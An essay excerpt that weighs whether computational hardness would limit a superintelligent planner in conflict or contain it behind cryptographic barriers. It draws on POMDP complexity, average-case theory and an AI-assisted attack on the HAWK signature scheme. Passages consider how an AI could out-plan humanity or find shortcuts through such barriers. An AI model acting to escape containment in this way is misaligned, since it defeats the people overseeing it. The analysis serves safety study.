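| 2. Agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes | No separate objection, but the ways around premise 1 apply here too |
| 3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others | Better code, special hardware and more computers can raise the size a great deal |
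| 4. Solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly more | In a competition, a small advantage can decide who wins |
| 5. Slightly higher rewards have small long-term effects | Advantages accumulate |
| 6. If each AI has small effects, so do all AIs together | Software is easy to copy, so there could be billions of AIs |

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. The objections are about hardness in general, with chess and route planning as frequent examples. Some of them are weaker when information is hidden.

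Settling for a nearly optimal answer works very well for route planning. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. But for POMDPs, Lusena and colleagues proved that unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time program can guarantee an estimate within any fixed percentage of the best reward. A planner that accepts imperfect plans therefore also needs good sensors or a problem easier than the worst case.

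Gwern also suggests randomized algorithms. These fail on conformant and contingent planning for the same reason quantum computers do. An ordinary program can simulate them in polynomial memory, which is not enough for these problems. POMCP and DESPOT sample at random and often work well, but they can't guarantee a good plan quickly on every problem.

Changing the problem is a more promising way to avoid the hardness when information is hidden. Gwern's examples are self-driving cars with laser sensors and warehouses with floor markings that robots use to locate themselves. If a planner can make the whole state visible, its POMDP becomes an MDP, which is easy to solve in a table encoding. More sensing would not simplify the travelling salesman problem in this way, because the whole map is already visible. In war, however, the enemy will try to jam or destroy the sensors.

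A planner might also try to control what it can't predict. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An anonymous complexity researcher, lazygraduatestudent, replied in an online debate that a problem can be intractable without being unstable. For example, working out perfect play in Go is intractable even though nothing in the game happens by chance.

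Hidden information makes premise 3 look stronger than Gwern allows, at least for planners that search exhaustively. Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the work of the recursive program for POMDPs by the number of actions times the number of observations. In the Tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, a computer a million times as fast can look about 7.7 steps further ahead in the same time. With ten actions and 100 observations, it gains only two steps. The effect is more extreme in contingent planning, where adding an eleventh hidden fact squares the number of beliefs. A program that lists them all would need a computer about 10³⁰⁸ times as fast to handle the extra fact in the same time.

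But two planners may use different methods. In the tests of conformant planners, one program solved in under a second a problem that another could not solve. The same theorem applies to both programs, but it describes how hard such planning problems are in general and does not limit how much one planner can outperform another on the cases they encounter.

Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading program in 2016, to show how small advantages accumulate. Komodo would score about 94% in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Luck matters more when information is hidden, so the same difference in skill may give a smaller advantage in each game. A player who wins 55% of games wins only 59% of five-game matches, but about 84% of 101-game matches. A small advantage is therefore more useful to a trading firm, which gets that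 many repetitions, than to a country that may fight a rival only once.

Copying itself helps a planner more with observing than with searching. A million copies can search a million times as many histories, which in the Tiger problem again adds only about eight steps. If the copies have cameras, they can also watch a million places, and with reliable links they can plan as a single agent. If an enemy cuts those links, they face the much harder problem of planning as separated teammates.

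### From the theorems to a real conflict

A problem can be hard in the worst case even if hard inputs are rare. We would need to know how common hard inputs are among actual wars before concluding that a superintelligence would struggle in one. Even defining "hard on average" is difficult, and *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) gives an example that shows why. Suppose a program takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ inputs, the average is about n² + 1. If a slower machine squares every running time, the average becomes about n⁴ + 2ⁿ, which is exponential, although the program is still fast on all inputs but one.

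Leonid Levin's definition avoids this. Under it, a program is fast on average if the chance that it needs more than T steps is at most p(n)/Tᶜ, for some polynomial p and some fixed c above 0. Squaring the running time only halves c. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that nobody had found the right techniques for applying this theory to natural problems, so for planning we have to rely on tests. Most of the problem families that Palacios and Geffner examined were much easier than the worst case, but researchers chose those families, and real conflicts may be less orderly.

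A real conflict also has a fixed size, while the theorems concern families of problems whose size grows without limit. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a planner may solve a particular case by exploiting some regularity in it, or find a way to avoid solving it. For any single yes-or-no question, some very fast program prints the right answer, and complexity theory does not measure how hard that program is to find.

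A finite problem can still be hard. In lazygraduatestudent's opinion, a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might be unable to determine who would win from a random Go position under perfect play. That may well be true, but the hardness theorems for Go, like those for chess, concern boards of growing size and so don't prove it. Proving that a particular campaign was too complex for any planner would likewise require a lower bound for a problem of the campaign's size.

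A planner can also win without playing optimally, as the programs that beat leading players at Stratego and Fog of War chess do. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us" and have better imperfect heuristics than the ones people got from evolution. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson writes that if P ≠ NP, robots that overtake us will still lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery.

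The room for improvement over human performance varies by task. In the one-round Tiger problem, anyone who waits for a lead of three reports is already following the best possible plan, so a superintelligence could not do better. In a large war, nobody knows the best possible plan or how much better it would be than what good commanders do. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* describes complexity as a soft limit, because a decent answer often takes little computation while each further improvement takes much more. Raye argues for universal limits but also expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

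Finally, the theorems apply to people as well as AIs. If a task is hard, lazygraduatestudent argues, "humans can't do it either". Gwern replied that this could equally suggest that AIs and people are about equally powerful. But a shared limit doesn't show whether they are, because one could still plan much better than the other within it.

The two sides may not face equally hard problems, though. A submarine captain can pick a random hiding place in a moment, while finding the submarine may take a long search. In matching pennies, a player who flips a coin wins half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent. A less intelligent side can therefore sometimes choose a contest in which extra intelligence helps little. Its protection comes from secrecy and chance, so it would remain even if P equalled PSPACE.

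### Enemies who look for hard cases

Someone who thinks the hardness results do limit a superintelligent planner can reply that the typical case is the wrong one to consider, because an enemy chooses the cases. In Gwern's example from programming, the sorting method quicksort is usually fast, but an attacker can overload a system by sending it lists that trigger quicksort's slow worst case. A military enemy could likewise choose the ground, the timing and the decoys to make the other side's planning as hard as possible.

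Whether this works depends on how hard it is to find hard cases. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) imagines a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with problems he can't solve. Impagliazzo describes several possible worlds, and nobody has proved which one is ours. In one of them, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, whatever efficient process generates them. Grouse might need a week there to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that he couldn't solve in a month. In other worlds, hard problems are quick to generate.

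An enemy commander has less freedom than Grouse, who can set any problem. The hardness proofs for planning need carefully designed worlds, and a commander has to work with the available terrain and forces. But attacking the planner's sensors is a simpler way to make planning harder. The quasi-polynomial algorithms need sensors whose quality stays above a fixed level, and an enemy with a jammer can push it below that level without solving any hard problem. This seems to me the stronger form of the reply, although jamming may also degrade the enemy's own sensors.

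Another reply is that small errors compound over a long plan. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that approximate solutions introduce "accumulated uncertainty". If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works 37% of the time. But small differences in reliability between planners also compound. If each step works 98% of the time, the plan works 13% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it works 90% of the time. A planner that observes the results can also correct many errors before they accumulate, so the reply is strongest for plans with irreversible steps or no feedback.

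### Barriers made of hard problems

Adams's proposal needs more than a theorem about worst cases. If a problem is hard only in the worst case, every fast program fails on some inputs, but these may be extremely rare. Cryptography therefore needs a way to generate problems that are almost all hard, as Impagliazzo explains.

The builder usually needs to know the answers too, so that authorized users can get through. In Pessiland, one of Impagliazzo's possible worlds, hard problems are easy to generate, but nobody can generate them together with their solutions. The hardest planning problems would also make poor locks. If the key were a conformant plan with more than 10³⁰⁸ actions, no authorized user could ever enter it.

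Encryption and digital signatures require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan say it is a long-standing open question whether P ≠ NP implies that such functions exist, and they survey results showing that certain kinds of proof can't establish this implication. So even a proof that P ≠ NP might not show that any cipher is secure. In practice, cryptographers trust that a particular problem is hard because experts have tried to solve it and failed.

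HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, shows how that trust can fail. Its secret key is a convenient description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Its public key describes the same lattice in a form that makes the secret key hard to recover. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. NIST, the US standards institute, had warned of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" in a message quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

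On 28 July 2026, three months after Adams's essay, Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher who was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could recover the key much faster. Claude found such a symmetry, and the attack reduces the search for the key to lattice problems with about half as many dimensions.

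| Version of HAWK | Earlier estimate of the work to find the key | With the new attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 10³² times |

Straznickas and Weis (2026) give the figures for the two larger versions in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. They also recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server. The larger versions remain impractical to break because the attack still takes exponential time. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

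No hardness theorem was wrong. In *Hawk*, Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues had proved that typical keys are as hard to break as the hardest ones, but only for larger parameters than HAWK used. The designers chose the smaller parameters based on experiments and estimates. A proof for HAWK's own parameters would not have prevented the attack, because the attack works on every key. Such a proof would show only that typical keys are as hard to break as the hardest ones, which may themselves be easier to break than anyone thought.

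An AI behind a barrier of this kind could look for such shortcuts itself. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the attack on HAWK used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. According to the post, public-key cryptography depends on a handful of problems that too few people have studied for anyone to be certain of them. The post describes ciphers with a shared secret key as sturdier, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Claude also made the best attack on a seven-round version of one such cipher, AES, 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher has ten rounds, and the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it doesn't threaten AES in use. A barrier built on AES would be much more likely to hold than one built on HAWK, but it isn't guaranteed to.

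An attacker may also avoid a hard problem rather than solve it. Gwern points to the US National Security Agency, which has stolen keys, tapped cables and planted bugs in computers instead of breaking strong ciphers. In reply, lazygraduatestudent imagines two devices, joined by a wire, that can only edit and encrypt text. To read the messages, even a superintelligence would have to break the cipher or get physical access to a device. Such a system could keep a secret from an AI, but the AI might not need the secret. In the submarine example, the searcher finds the target within four days without intercepting any messages.
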